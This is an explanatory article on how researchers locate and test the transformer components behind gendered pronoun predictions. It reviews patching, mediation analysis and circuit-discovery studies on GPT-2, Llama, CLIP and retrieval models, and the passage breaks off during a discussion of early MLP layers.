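# How a transformer computes gender bias: proposed algorithms and how to test them

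## What a biased prediction is, and what it would mean to explain it

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. Developers train it on large amounts of human writing, and it reproduces associations in that writing, including those between occupations and gender. After the words "The nurse said that", a model may rate "she" several times as likely as "he", even though the sentence doesn't specify the nurse's gender. Researchers call this gender bias. It has become a test case for mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out, step by step, what a trained network computes. Researchers in that field have identified parts of several small networks that change the choice of pronoun when altered. An explanation of the bias also has to include what those parts compute, which is harder to determine.

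### Measuring one biased prediction

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) tests the nurse sentence on GPT-2, a family of English-language models that OpenAI released in 2019. After "The nurse said that", "she" had a probability of 22.4% and "he" 3.1%. Other words shared the remaining three quarters or so. Changing "nurse" to "man" raised the probability of "he" to 31.5% and lowered that of "she" to 2.4%.

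A network produces these percentages from raw scores, or logits, one for each word in its vocabulary. A function called softmax raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the sum over all words. That sum is the same for "she" and "he", so it cancels when one probability is divided by the other, and the gap between the two scores equals the logarithm of the ratio:

$$\text{logit difference} = s_{\text{she}} - s_{\text{he}} = \ln\frac{p(\text{she})}{p(\text{he})}$$

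This gives ln(22.4/3.1), or about +1.98, for the nurse sentence and ln(2.4/31.5), or about −2.57, for the man sentence. Changing one word therefore moves the prediction by about 4.55. Vig and colleagues report the same shift as a ratio, with the odds of "he" against "she" rising from 0.14 to 13.1, a proportional increase of roughly 93. The logarithmic form is more convenient for looking inside a network because the network builds its scores by addition.

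Training produces the gap, since the average proportional change over many professions was 0.12 in a copy of GPT-2 small with random weights, compared with 112 in the trained model. Vig and colleagues define an unbiased model as one that gives both pronouns equal probability after a profession, or a logit difference of zero. This is a standard of fairness, and a model that matched its training text perfectly would usually fail to meet it.

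Vig and colleagues also put "woman" into each of their 17 sentence templates ("The … said that", "The … cried because" and so on), and "she" came out between 2.5 and 45.1 times as likely as "he", a logit difference of about 0.9 to 3.8. The +1.98 for "nurse" falls within that range, so the model favours "she" after "nurse" as strongly as it does after "woman" in some sentences. The wording around the subject also matters a good deal, which is a reason not to base a theory on one prompt.

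### Factual and stereotypical gender

"Man" and "nurse" change a model's pronoun prediction for different reasons. English nouns have no grammatical gender, but some carry gender in their meaning. *GKnow* (Veloso and Schütze, 2026) calls this factual gender. "Woman" goes with "she" and "brother" with "he" because of what the words mean. Stereotypical gender is the association that a word such as "nurse" or "pilot" has acquired from society, and it can differ between periods and cultures. A model that gave "she" and "he" equal odds after "The man said that" would have lost some knowledge of English, whereas one that gave them equal odds after "The nurse said that" would not.

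Factual and stereotypical gender are harder to separate than the definitions suggest. Veloso and Schütze follow earlier work in counting first names as factual, but concede that guessing a person's gender from a name can be wrong. Vig and colleagues used crowdsourced ratings that scored each profession from −1 to 1 for both definitional and stereotypical gender. "Actress" is female by definition, for example, and "nurse" by stereotype. They combined 169 professions with the 17 templates to make the 2,873 prompts in the Professions dataset, and excluded the words with definitional gender from their averages.

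The running example compares a stereotypical word with a factual one, "man", because "man" gives a clear case of what the network does when the gender is not in doubt. But only the stereotypical word names an occupation, so a part of the network that responds to occupations will behave differently in the two sentences even if it has nothing to do with gender.

Bias can also appear outside pronoun prediction. Vig and colleagues used a second dataset, WinoBias, whose sentences contain two occupations and a pronoun, as in "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". A model that prefers the continuation "was caring" has in effect linked "she" to the nurse, while one that prefers "was screaming" has linked it to the farmer. A model could be much more biased on one test than on the other.

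Both tests treat gender as a choice between two values. Vig and colleagues considered this a shortcoming, so they also tested singular "they", using "person" in place of "man" or "woman". The results were hard to interpret. In a small version of GPT-2, the probability of "they" after "The … said that" was at most 4.2% for any profession, while that of "he" ranged from 1.1% to 31.8%, and it was unclear from the probabilities whether "they" was singular or referred to a group. Veloso and Schütze record "they" as a third option alongside the expected pronoun and its opposite, but a logit difference between "she" and "he" doesn't measure how likely "they" is.

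The evidence is also mostly from English, and results may not carry over to languages that mark gender on nouns and adjectives. The models are small and open, ranging from a version of GPT-2 with 82 million parameters to models with about 8 billion, such as the Llama-3.1 8B that Veloso and Schütze studied. It is not known whether the leading models of 2026 work the same way.

### The parts of a transformer

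These models are all transformers, which are networks that process text as a sequence of positions. "The nurse said that" has four, one per word. (Longer words may take up several positions; Vig and colleagues kept only professions that fit in one.) At each position the network keeps a vector, a list of several hundred numbers in a small model and many thousands in a large one. The vector starts as a stored representation of the word, and each layer reads from it and adds something to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel. It does no processing itself, but layers pass information to one another through it.

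Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP. The MLP acts on one position at a time. It multiplies the residual stream vector at that position by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to get the vector it adds back to the residual stream. The numbers between the two matrices, after the non-linear function, are the MLP's neurons. Each neuron responds to some pattern in the residual stream and adds its own fixed vector in proportion to the strength of the response.

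Attention heads do the other job, which is to move information between positions. GPT-2 small has 12 in each of its 12 layers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the output of one head at position *i* as

$$\text{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}$$

Here $x_j$ is the residual stream at position *j*, and the sum runs over position *i* and everything before it. The weights $a_{ij}$ are positive and add up to one. They make up the attention pattern, which determines how much the head takes from each position. The matrix $W_{OV}$ is the value path. It determines what the head copies from a position once it attends there. The weights come from a separate matrix, $W_{QK}$, which scores how well position *i* matches each earlier one:

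$$a_i = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{x_i W_{QK} X_{\le i}^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

The matrix $X_{\le i}$ stacks the vectors up to position *i*, and $d_h$ is the head's internal size, a constant that keeps the scores in a reasonable range.

Elhage and colleagues stress that the two halves are separable. In the running example, a head at position 4, "that", might put most of its attention on position 2. Replacing "nurse" with "man" can change the head's output because the vector at position 2 is different, so the head copies something different, or because "man" attracts more or less attention than "nurse" did, or both. An account of the head should specify which of these happens.

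At the end, the network takes the vector at the last position and multiplies it by one stored vector per word to get the logits. With $u_{\text{she}}$ and $u_{\text{he}}$ for the two stored vectors, the logit difference is

$$x_{\text{last}} \cdot (u_{\text{she}} - u_{\text{he}})$$

Dunefsky and Cohan (2024) emphasize that this logit difference is a linear function of the network's output. Since $x_{\text{last}}$ is a sum, the logit difference splits into one contribution from each head, one from each MLP layer and one from the starting vector, ignoring a rescaling step. A head that adds 0.5 along this direction shifts the logit difference by 0.5 towards "she". The head may also affect the prediction indirectly by changing what later layers receive.

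The two prompts differ only at position 2, the prediction comes from position 4, and MLP layers cannot move information between positions. So at least one attention head must carry the difference between "nurse" and "man" forward, either directly to "that" or through "said".

### Patching and ablation

Finding out which parts matter takes an experiment. The standard one is activation patching, and *PatchLens* (2026) describes it as two prompts and three runs. On the running example it goes like this:

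1. Run the model on "The man said that" and save the output of every component, meaning any part that one can alter separately: a head, an MLP layer, a neuron or a connection between them.
2. Run it on "The nurse said that" and note the logit difference, +1.98.
3. Run it on the nurse sentence again, but overwrite the output of one component with the value saved from the man sentence. Let everything after it recompute, and read off the new logit difference.

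If the result is still +1.98, swapping that component made no difference to the prediction. If it drops to −2.57, the swap alone produced the whole change. Most results lie in between. A drop to +0.5, for example, would be 1.48 out of a possible 4.55, or about a third. Vig and colleagues call the change from such a swap the component's indirect effect. They also ran the reverse experiment, in which the word changes to "man" while the component keeps its "nurse" value. Experimenters can run a network on the same sentence under as many conditions as they like, unlike in a medical trial, where one patient can't receive both the drug and the placebo at the same time.

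Putting a "man" value into the nurse run tests whether the original value was necessary for "she", while putting a "nurse" value into the man run tests whether it is sufficient. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses a toy case to show that the two tests can give different answers. Suppose "she" wins only when two heads both carry the nurse signal. Then swapping out either one breaks the prediction, but adding either one to the man run has no effect. If instead one head is enough and the second is a backup, adding either one produces "she", but swapping out either one has no effect, so an experimenter who only removes heads one at a time will conclude that neither matters. This happens in real models too. The paper cites a measurement in which backup components made up for about 70% of what a disabled one had contributed.

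Ablation is cruder and needs only one prompt. The experimenter sets the component's output to zero, or to its average over many sentences, and checks how much the +1.98 changes. This removes all the information in the output, which may include that the sentence is English, that a clause is about to begin, and that the subject is a nurse. Patching from the man sentence preserves whatever the two sentences have in common, so Heimersheim and Nanda prefer it in most situations.

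They also prefer the logit difference as a metric, but their warning about it applies here. Damage that pushes a model towards treating all words alike will pull the logit difference of +1.98 towards zero, just as removing a bias would. Looking at the two probabilities separately is an easy way to distinguish the two. If "she" and "he" have both fallen to a fraction of a percent, the intervention damaged the model's ability to process the sentence, whatever its effect on gender bias.

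### Three claims about a component

Papers on gender bias use words like "encodes", "mediates" and "mechanism" for findings of quite different strength. It helps to separate three claims.

The weakest claim is that information about gender is present in the network. To support it, a researcher collects activations for many words, trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the gender associated with each word, and tests it on words it has not seen. A control with randomly assigned labels helps to show that the probe is not just learning the task by itself. If the probe succeeds, gender can be recovered from that place in the network, but as Ferrando and colleagues point out, even a very accurate probe is no evidence that the model uses the information. The vector at "nurse" could contain information about nurses that does not affect which pronoun the model predicts.

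A stronger claim, that a component affects the output, requires an intervention such as patching or ablation. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that if changing some activations changes how often a model refuses harmful requests, one may conclude only that intervening there alters refusal under the conditions tested. The result does not establish that this is *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold for new kinds of prompt.

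An effect also doesn't show that the component matters because of gender. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, studied a different problem, how a misleading hint influences a model's explanations of its own answers. One direction in the model's activations tracked the hint almost perfectly, and altering the activations along it produced the largest effect in the study. Eftekharizadeh then fitted a second direction in the same way, but with the hint labels scrambled. Altering the activations along this direction reproduced 61 to 76 percent of the effect. The equivalent control for gender would be a direction fitted to shuffled gender labels, and only the effect beyond that control's would be evidence that the component matters because of gender.

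The strongest claim is that a component carries out a stated step of an algorithm. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) divides such an explanation into the "what", which is the algorithm, and the "where", which is its place in the network. Suppose patching one head moves the nurse sentence from +1.98 most of the way to −2.57. Earlier layers may have already computed a gender value at "nurse", which the head copies to the last position. Or the head may copy the identity of the word, which a later MLP layer uses to make "she" more likely. Both accounts predict the same patching result, so we can't use it to choose between them.

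Other patches might show whether the head carries only a gender value or the word's identity. If it carries only a gender value, patching from "man", "king" or "brother" should have the same effect as long as the words have the same value, and the patch should transfer nothing else about the word. If it carries the word's identity, the patch may also change predictions unrelated to gender. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, treats identifying what a component carries as a separate task from locating important components. A variable in a proposed algorithm passes its test when changing the variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the component in the network. This kind of patching is called an interchange intervention.

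The match must also hold on prompts other than the ones that suggested it. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) raises the possibility that a variable exists only on the narrow set of inputs researchers used to find it, a risk that grows as search methods become more powerful. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that a correctly identified computation may still be one of several that together produce the behaviour. A complete account of the nurse sentence would therefore have to explain the whole 4.55, including any part that reaches the pronoun by a second route.

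## Which heads, connections and neurons affect gendered predictions

Activation patching tests one component at a time, and even GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads and more than 32,000 connections between its parts. Since 2020, several teams have systematically searched for the components that affect gendered predictions. Most report that a small part of the network produces a large share of the effect, but they disagree about which part.

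### Causal mediation analysis

Vig and colleagues ran the first of these searches using causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for separating a treatment's direct and indirect effects. Suppose a drug causes headaches, patients take aspirin for them, and the aspirin also affects the disease. The drug then affects the disease both directly and through aspirin, which is the mediator. In a language model, the treatment is a change of word, the outcome is the prediction, and any component in between can be the mediator.

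The outcome $y$ is the probability of the anti-stereotypical pronoun divided by that of the stereotypical one. For "The nurse said that", this is the probability of "he" over that of "she", or 0.14. Let $y_{a,b}$ be its value when the sentence contains word *a* but the component under study has the output it would have for word *b*. The three effects are then

$$\text{total} = \frac{y_{\text{man},\,\text{man}}}{y_{\text{nurse},\,\text{nurse}}} - 1$$

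$$\text{direct} = \frac{y_{\text{man},\,\text{nurse}}}{y_{\text{nurse},\,\text{nurse}}} - 1$$

$$\text{indirect} = \frac{y_{\text{nurse},\,\text{man}}}{y_{\text{nurse},\,\text{nurse}}} - 1$$

and Vig and colleagues average each one over all the sentences in a dataset. The total effect for the nurse sentence is about 93. The indirect effect comes from the ordinary patching experiment, and the direct effect from the reverse one, in which the component keeps its "nurse" output.

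These effects are ratios, so a swap that moves the logit difference by Δ towards the anti-stereotypical pronoun has an effect of $e^{\Delta} - 1$, which grows exponentially with Δ. For example, a swap that lowers the nurse sentence's logit difference from +1.98 to +0.5 produces about a third of the full shift, but its indirect effect is only 3.4, less than 4% of the total effect of 93. An indirect effect measured this way is therefore a poor guide to a component's share of the full shift.

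### Ten heads and a few hundred numbers

Vig and colleagues used WinoBias to search for attention heads that affect gendered predictions. In one sentence about a nurse and a farmer, they changed the final "she" to "he" and measured how this changed the odds of "was screaming" against "was caring". To test a head, they kept the "she" sentence but gave the head the attention weights it had in the "he" sentence. This changes where the head reads from but not its value path.

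In GPT-2 small, a few heads in the middle layers had much larger indirect effects than the rest. Vig and colleagues then built a group of heads greedily, at each step adding the one that raised the joint effect most. Ten heads were enough to match the effect of swapping all 144, and the first six came from layers 4 and 5. The other 134 may still affect predictions, since many heads reduce the effect and can cancel out others that raise it.

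The attention patterns of the top three heads suggest that they help work out whom the pronoun refers to. In the nurse and farmer sentence, one head attends from the pronoun to the stereotypical occupation, another to the words just after that occupation, and the third to the other occupation.

The bias in this experiment is small, however. The total effect for GPT-2 small was 0.25, which is a shift of about 0.22 in the log odds, compared with a shift of 4.55 when "nurse" becomes "man". The 0.25 was measured on a filtered dataset that left out sentences with a negative or very small effect. On all 160 sentences, the total effect was 0.115. Larger versions of GPT-2 showed more bias on the same test, with a total effect of 1.05 in the largest.

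For the second search, on the Professions dataset, Vig and colleagues swapped individual entries of the vector that each layer passes on (768 per layer in GPT-2 small) at the position of the profession word. They call these entries neurons, but they are not the neurons inside an MLP. Swapping about 4% of the entries together (roughly 400 out of 10,000) matched the effect of swapping all of them. Of those roughly 400 entries, 57% were in the word embedding (the stored vector that represents the word at the start) or the first layer.

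The effect peaks early partly because of how the experiment is designed. Swapping the whole embedding of "nurse" for that of "man" is the same as changing the word, so the embedding has to carry the full effect. The more informative result is that so few of the embedding's numbers are enough. The early peak also may not generalize to other models. Vig and colleagues repeated the neuron search on five models outside the GPT-2 family, and none had quite the same pattern. In most, the effect declined gradually from layer to layer, and in one, Transformer-XL, it rose over the first third of the network.

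The paper also concludes that neurons reinforce one another while heads work mostly independently. In GPT-2 small, the effects of single neurons add up to 4.0, whereas swapping all of them at once gives 112.3. For heads on WinoBias, the sum of the separate effects was within about 11% of the joint effect in every version of GPT-2. But measuring effects as ratios would produce some of this contrast even without interaction. If two neurons each triple the odds, each has an effect of 2, and together they multiply the odds by nine, an effect of 8, even though their contributions to the logit difference add. When effects are as small as those on WinoBias, $e^{\Delta} - 1$ is close to Δ, the change in the logit difference, so the separate effects add up to roughly the joint effect. Repeating the comparison in logit differences would show how much the components interact.

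### Three search methods on the same sentences

Chintam, Beloch and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias*, asked whether different search methods find the same components. They used GPT-2 small and the same 17 templates with a longer list of 299 professions, which gave 5,083 sentences. They paired each sentence with a copy that had "man" or "woman" in place of the profession, whichever went against the stereotype. They made every swap at the last word, where the model predicts the pronoun, and replaced a head's whole output instead of only its attention weights.

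The baseline, mediation analysis, scored each head separately and kept the ten with the highest scores. This can miss heads that matter only in combination. Greedily adding heads one at a time would help, but each addition requires retesting all the remaining heads.

For comparison, Chintam and colleagues ran automated circuit discovery (ACDC), which Arthur Conmy and colleagues had introduced earlier that year. ACDC treats the network as a graph whose nodes are heads and MLP layers and whose edges are the connections between them. Each component's input is a sum taken from the residual stream, so an experimenter can corrupt one edge by changing one term of that sum for one component. For example, a head in layer 9 would receive the "man" version of the layer 3 MLP's output, while every other component still received the "nurse" version. ACDC goes through the edges in turn and deletes each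 one whose corruption makes little difference. Chintam and colleagues set the threshold at a change of 0.01 in the gap between the two pronouns' probabilities. The remaining edges form the circuit.

They also designed a method of their own, DiffMask+, which learns all the choices together. Every head *i* gets a weight $m_i$ between 0 and 1, and its output becomes a mixture of the original and the counterfactual one:

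$$h_i' = (1 - m_i)\, h_i + m_i\, \tilde{h}_i$$

Training adjusts the weights to make the anti-stereotypical pronoun as likely as possible relative to the stereotypical one. It also penalises solutions that use more than about ten heads or that disturb the model's predictions for other words.

All three methods had five of their top ten heads in common, far more than the average of about 0.05 expected from three random selections of ten from 144. Most of the selected heads were in the last four layers. DiffMask+ also chose four heads that the other two methods did not, which Chintam and colleagues think may be because it penalizes disturbing other predictions. A head that moves gender along with a lot of other information would score well in mediation analysis but badly in DiffMask+.

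The agreement makes it unlikely that the five shared heads are an artifact of one algorithm. But all three searches used the same sentences, replacement words and position, so the agreement can't rule out errors caused by the set-up.

### Why one study found middle layers and the other late ones

Both studies looked at attention heads in GPT-2 small, yet one found the important heads in the middle of the network and the other near the end. They tested different operations:

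| Search | Change to the sentence | What the researchers swapped | Largest effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vig and colleagues, heads | "she" becomes "he" | attention weights at the pronoun | middle layers |
| Vig and colleagues, neurons | profession becomes "man" or "woman" | entries of the vector at the profession | embedding and first layer |
| Chintam and colleagues, heads | profession becomes "man" or "woman" | head outputs at the last word | last four layers |

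Chintam and colleagues attribute the difference to the datasets. In pronoun resolution, as in WinoBias, a model must decide which of two people "she" refers to, whereas in pronoun prediction it must choose between "she" and "he" for the only person in the sentence. A network could well use different heads for the two tasks.

The result also depends on whether we swap a head's attention weights or its output. The two versions of a WinoBias sentence are identical up to the final pronoun, and GPT-2 reads from left to right, so the vectors at the earlier words are identical too. A head at the pronoun can only take something different from those words by weighting them differently, so swapping attention weights is a sensible test. In the Professions sentences, the earlier word changes, so a head can copy something different even if its attention weights stay the same. Suppose a late head at "that"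 puts 60% of its attention on position 2 whether the word there is "nurse" or "man". What it copies adds 0.3 to the logit difference for "nurse" and subtracts 0.5 for "man". Swapping its output would move the logit difference by 0.8, but swapping its attention weights would have no effect.

The two studies used different datasets and different operations, so either could explain why their results differ. Swapping whole outputs on WinoBias and attention weights on the Professions sentences would separate the two effects, but neither study included these tests. Until someone runs them, the results are best read as answers to two different questions about GPT-2 small rather than as competing accounts of one mechanism.

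The early neurons and the late heads are easier to reconcile. Vig and colleagues found the neurons at the profession word, where the gender information enters, and Chintam and colleagues found the heads at the last word, which that information must reach to affect the prediction. They suggest that the late heads carry gender information from the profession word to the last word, but their search did not test this directly.

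### Ranking connections with gradients

Testing edges one by one is slow, because each needs its own run of the model. Edge attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate. It relies on the gradient, which gives the rate at which the final measurement would change if one number inside the network changed slightly. A single backward pass through the network computes the gradient for every internal number at once. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, write the score of an edge from component *u* to component *v* as a product, which in simplified notation is

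$$\text{score} = c_u \cdot g_v$$

Here $c_u$ is the output of *u* in the corrupted run minus its output in the clean run, and $g_v$ is the gradient of the measurement, such as the logit difference, at the input of *v* in the clean run. The score is the change in *u*'s output multiplied by the measurement's sensitivity to that change at *v*. Ranking all the edges takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many edges there are.

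The estimate assumes that the sensitivity stays constant over the whole change. This assumption fails where the measurement is locally flat. For example, a probability near 1 hardly moves when its logit changes a little, so the gradient is close to zero even if a large change would reverse the prediction. A variant called EAP-IG reduces the problem by averaging the gradient over several points between the corrupted and the clean input, but it requires more passes.

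Chandna, Bashir and Sen (2025), in *Dissecting Bias in LLMs*, applied edge attribution patching to GPT-2 small, GPT-2 Large and Llama-2, a 2023 Meta model with about 7 billion parameters. For their gender prompts, they inserted 320 professions into two sentence templates, as in "The doctor did a mistake, and everyone scolded" and "The doctor did a miracle, and everyone praised". They corrupted a prompt by replacing the profession with either "xyz" or "broadcaster", the profession for which the models' predictions were closest to neutral. They considered measuring either the total probability of male words among the ten most likely next words or that total minus the total for female words. For their main experiments, they used "broadcaster" and the male total alone.

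### How localised is the bias?

Chandna and colleagues conclude that bias is "highly localized". Their main evidence is that, as they ablate more of the top-ranked edges, the bias measurement falls by over 90% within the top 40% of edges in GPT-2 small and Llama-2, and within the top 60% in GPT-2 Large.

Counting 40% of the edges as localised is a loose use of the term, since that is about 13,000 of the 32,491 edges in this analysis of GPT-2 small and more than 600,000 in Llama-2. Ablating that many edges would probably disrupt most of what the model does. The measurement can't distinguish this damage from a loss of bias, because the total probability of male words also falls when a damaged model stops predicting pronouns. The paper has no matching curve for randomly chosen edges, which would show how much of the drop comes from damage alone.

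A separate experiment gives better evidence that gender bias is partly concentrated in a small share of edges. Corrupting only the top 400 edges of GPT-2 small, just over 1% of the total, lowered its gender bias by about a fifth.

The layer counts are also mixed. In GPT-2 small the important edges are concentrated in layers 2 to 6, but in Llama-2 they are spread over layers 0 to 11 and 30 to 31, which is 14 of its 32 layers. The highest-ranked edges are not obviously specific to gender, and most predictions probably depend on connections like these, whatever the subject. In GPT-2 small the top edge for gender bias runs from the word embeddings to the first MLP. In GPT-2 Large it runs from the last MLP to the logits, and the same edge ranks first for nationality bias, the other bias the paper covers.

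The abstract and introduction describe the important edges as unstable, but this applies mainly to nationality. Chandna and colleagues tested two kinds of stability:

- They compared the top edges across sentence structures for both biases. For nationality, adding "As expected," to the start of "Afghan people are so" left the two sets with little in common. For gender, the "mistake" and "miracle" sentences shared a substantial part of their top edges.
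- They fine-tuned the models, either on text favourable to every nationality or on Shakespeare, and found that the top edges changed. They show this result only for nationality.

So there is no evidence here on whether fine-tuning changes which edges are behind gender bias. The overlap between the gender sentences is encouraging, but it's an easy test because the sentences have the same grammar and differ in two words. The top edges for male-biased and female-biased prompts also overlapped heavily, which would fit either a shared mechanism for both directions or general-purpose edges that score highly on any prompt of this form.

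### Searches from 2026

Two papers from 2026 extend this work beyond text generation. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models* (Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff, August) studied five search models that turn a query and a document into vectors and score how well they match. Each document had male, female and neutral versions that were otherwise the same. Patching showed that the difference in score starts in the embeddings of the gendered words and reaches the final vector through a few attention heads in the last two layers. This resembles the combined findings from GPT-2, where early effects appear at the gendered word and late heads collect them. The exception was MiniLM, where the effects were weaker and spread over more heads.

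The important heads do more than carry gender. Ablating them reduced the score gaps overall, but when one of the documents was neutral, it did not reduce the largest gaps. Chen and colleagues found that in those pairs the neutral word also occurred in the query, as in "when is a partner too tall?". The same heads attend more to words that match the query when the document is relevant. Part of the apparent preference for one gender was therefore ordinary word matching, though these heads would have been labelled as gender heads in a search that tested only for gender.

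In *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026) looked for heads that contribute to gender bias in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They had it classify 25,416 photographs of people into 42 occupations. Before ablation, it labelled 78% of female doctors as nurses, compared with 39% of male doctors. They ranked heads by how closely their output aligned with text such as "woman" or "man" compared with the names of occupations, and then ablated four of the model's 384 heads. They measured bias with Cramér's V, which runs from 0, when predictions are unrelated to gender, to 1. The ablation reduced it from 0.381 to 0.362 and slightly increased accuracy.

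Yasser and colleagues also tested random heads, a control missing from Chandna and colleagues' curve. Ten random sets of four heads from the same layers left the measure at 0.381 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.002. The comparison favors the chosen heads somewhat, because Yasser and colleagues tuned the thresholds for choosing them on the same bias measure and images. But the gap between the chosen and random heads is more than nine standard deviations, so tuning is unlikely to explain all of it.

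The overall reduction was only 5%, but it was much larger for some occupations, mostly because of one head in the final layer. Ablating this head alone raised the share of female doctors the model labelled correctly from 13% to 26%. The same method found no comparable heads for age bias. The search covered only the last four layers, so it can't show whether earlier heads affect gender or age bias.

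Zhang and colleagues returned to small language models to test a new search method, Spectral Circuit Analysis, on twelve tasks, two of which involve gendered predictions. The Gender Bias task compares prompts such as "The photographer wished that" with "The man wished that". The Gendered Pronoun task compares male and female names. Spectral Circuit Analysis ranks components without corrupted prompts. It computes gradients for 100 sentences per task, each in five paraphrases, and looks for directions that the gradients share. A component ranks highly if it accounts for a large part of those directions.

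One study compared methods by replacing the top-ranked heads' activations with corrupted ones and recording how fast the model's correct behaviour disappeared. On Gender Bias in GPT-2 small, the new method's first ten heads did better than those from three versions of edge attribution patching (EAP). On Gendered Pronoun it did worse, needing 20 to 40 heads to match what EAP-IG achieved with 5 to 15. In Pythia-160M, which has the same number of layers and heads as GPT-2 small, it fell behind on both tasks. No method was reliably best, even on two closely related tasks in small models.

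Zhang and colleagues also found no heads specific to the pronoun tasks among the ten most important components. Those ten included general-purpose components from the early layers and heads specialised for other tasks, such as subject-verb agreement. Restricting the residual stream to the directions of a small set of agreement heads raised the logit difference by 2.20 on Gender Bias and 0.95 on Gendered Pronoun, compared with 0.53 to 0.80 on the agreement tasks. They infer that GPT-2 small predicts pronouns using components that serve other purposes.

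The raw difference is misleadingly large because Gender Bias has a wider scale than the agreement tasks. Nine general-purpose components raised Gender Bias by 4.51 and agreement by about 1.8. Relative to those increases, the agreement heads matter about as much for pronouns as for verbs, which would still be a striking degree of sharing. This may not hold in other models, because in Pythia-160M the general-purpose components were in layers 9 and 10 rather than at the start of the network.

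### What a ranking depends on

Each of these searches ranks components or edges by how much a measurement changes when the experimenter alters them. The ranking depends on three choices made before the search begins, one of which is the choice of prompts. The effect of the prompts is clearest in Chandna and colleagues' nationality results, where adding two words to the start of a sentence changed most of the top-ranked edges.

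Which components rank highly depends on how the change in the model's output is measured. With a logit difference, a component scores highly if it changes the logit of "she" relative to that of "he". Some versions of edge attribution patching instead measure how far the whole distribution over next words shifts. Zhang and colleagues point out that this measure has no direction, so it doesn't distinguish edges that strengthen a prediction from edges that weaken it. For gender bias, the resulting list would mix components that increase the bias with components that counteract it.

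The corrupted prompt determines which difference from the original prompt the search traces. Replacing "nurse" with "man" removes an occupation and its female stereotype, and adds a factual male gender. Replacing it with "broadcaster" removes most of the stereotype but keeps an occupation, while "xyz" leaves neither an occupation nor a real English word. In GPT-2 small, on prompts with a male bias, Chandna and colleagues found that the top edges alone came within 0.04 of the full model's score with "broadcaster" but only within 0.15 with "xyz". Nearly all the results for GPT-2's heads and neurons use "man" or "woman" as the replacement, so a component ranked near the top may be responding to the stereotype, the factual gender of the replacement, or the missing occupation.

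## The path from the profession word to the pronoun

In GPT-2, the searches found early effects at the profession word and late effects at the last word. A three-step account connects the two:

1. Early MLP layers add gender information to the residual stream at "nurse".
2. Attention heads carry that information to the last position, "that".
3. Later layers at the last position turn it into a higher score for "she" than for "he".

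The account comes from research on how language models recall facts. Chintam and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Mor Geva and colleagues, which reports that the lower MLP layers add information to the vector at the subject of a sentence and later attention heads extract information from that vector. If gendered predictions work the same way, a model retrieves the link between "nurse" and "she" much as it retrieves any other association with nurses.

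*Interpreting Bias in Large Language Models* (Prakash and Lee, 2024) tested all three steps on LLaMA-3-8B, LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Prakash and Lee put 40 stereotypically male and 15 stereotypically female occupations into 15 sentence templates. They counted how often each patch reversed which pronoun scored higher, so that "he" scored higher than "she" after "nurse", or lower after "doctor".

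| What Prakash and Lee patched | LLaMA-3-8B | Mistral-7B | LLaMA-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP layers 1 to 5, at the profession word | 75% reversed | 73% | fewer |
| Top 10 to 100 attention heads | none | none | none |
| Whole attention layers, up to layer 20 | 80% | under 50% | about 70% |
| Whole attention layers, up to layer 25 | not reported | 83% | 85% |
| MLP layers 21 and above, at the last word | 7% | 3% | none |

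Counting reversals is an all-or-nothing measure. A patch that lowers the nurse sentence from +1.98 to +0.1 counts as a failure, but a patch to a sentence that starts at +0.1 can count as a success after only a slight decrease. The percentages therefore don't show how much of the preference each group of components contributes.

### Step one: gender at the profession word

The first step takes the stored vector for "nurse", plus anything that early attention heads have added from the words before it, and adds gender information. It would count against this step if swapping the early MLP outputs for those of an opposite-gender word left the pronoun unchanged, or if a same-gender swap changed the pronoun as much as an opposite-gender swap.

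Prakash and Lee ran the first of these tests. They recorded the MLP outputs at "wrestler" and "nanny", then put the "wrestler" values into sentences about stereotypically female occupations and the "nanny" values into sentences about male ones. In LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B, patching a single layer between 1 and 6 was often enough to reverse the pronouns, and patching layers 1 to 5 together reversed them in about three quarters of sentences, but the pronouns were harder to reverse in LLaMA-2-7B.

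Prakash and Lee's result is more informative than the early peak that Vig and colleagues found in GPT-2, which came partly from the design of their experiment. Prakash and Lee left the stored vector for "nurse" in place and changed only what the MLP layers added to it. When the pronoun still reverses, those additions have outweighed any gender information in the stored vector.

However, the patch transfers everything the MLP layers compute about wrestlers, including their sport and build. Prakash and Lee didn't try same-gender swaps and used only one source word for each gender, so some of the effect could come from peculiarities of "wrestler" and "nanny".

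Prakash and Lee did check whether the models still wrote about the original occupation. For 20 reversed sentences per model, they had the patched model generate another 30 tokens (words or pieces of words). The pronoun switched in every case in LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B and in 80% of cases in LLaMA-2-7B. The text stayed recognisably tied to the occupation in 40% of continuations from LLaMA-3-8B, 55% from Mistral-7B and 75% from LLaMA-2-7B. Unclear continuations were not counted as retaining the occupation, so 40% may be too low. But even 100% would not show that the patch moved only gender, because the stored vector for the original word remained in the residual stream and the model could have recovered the occupation from it.

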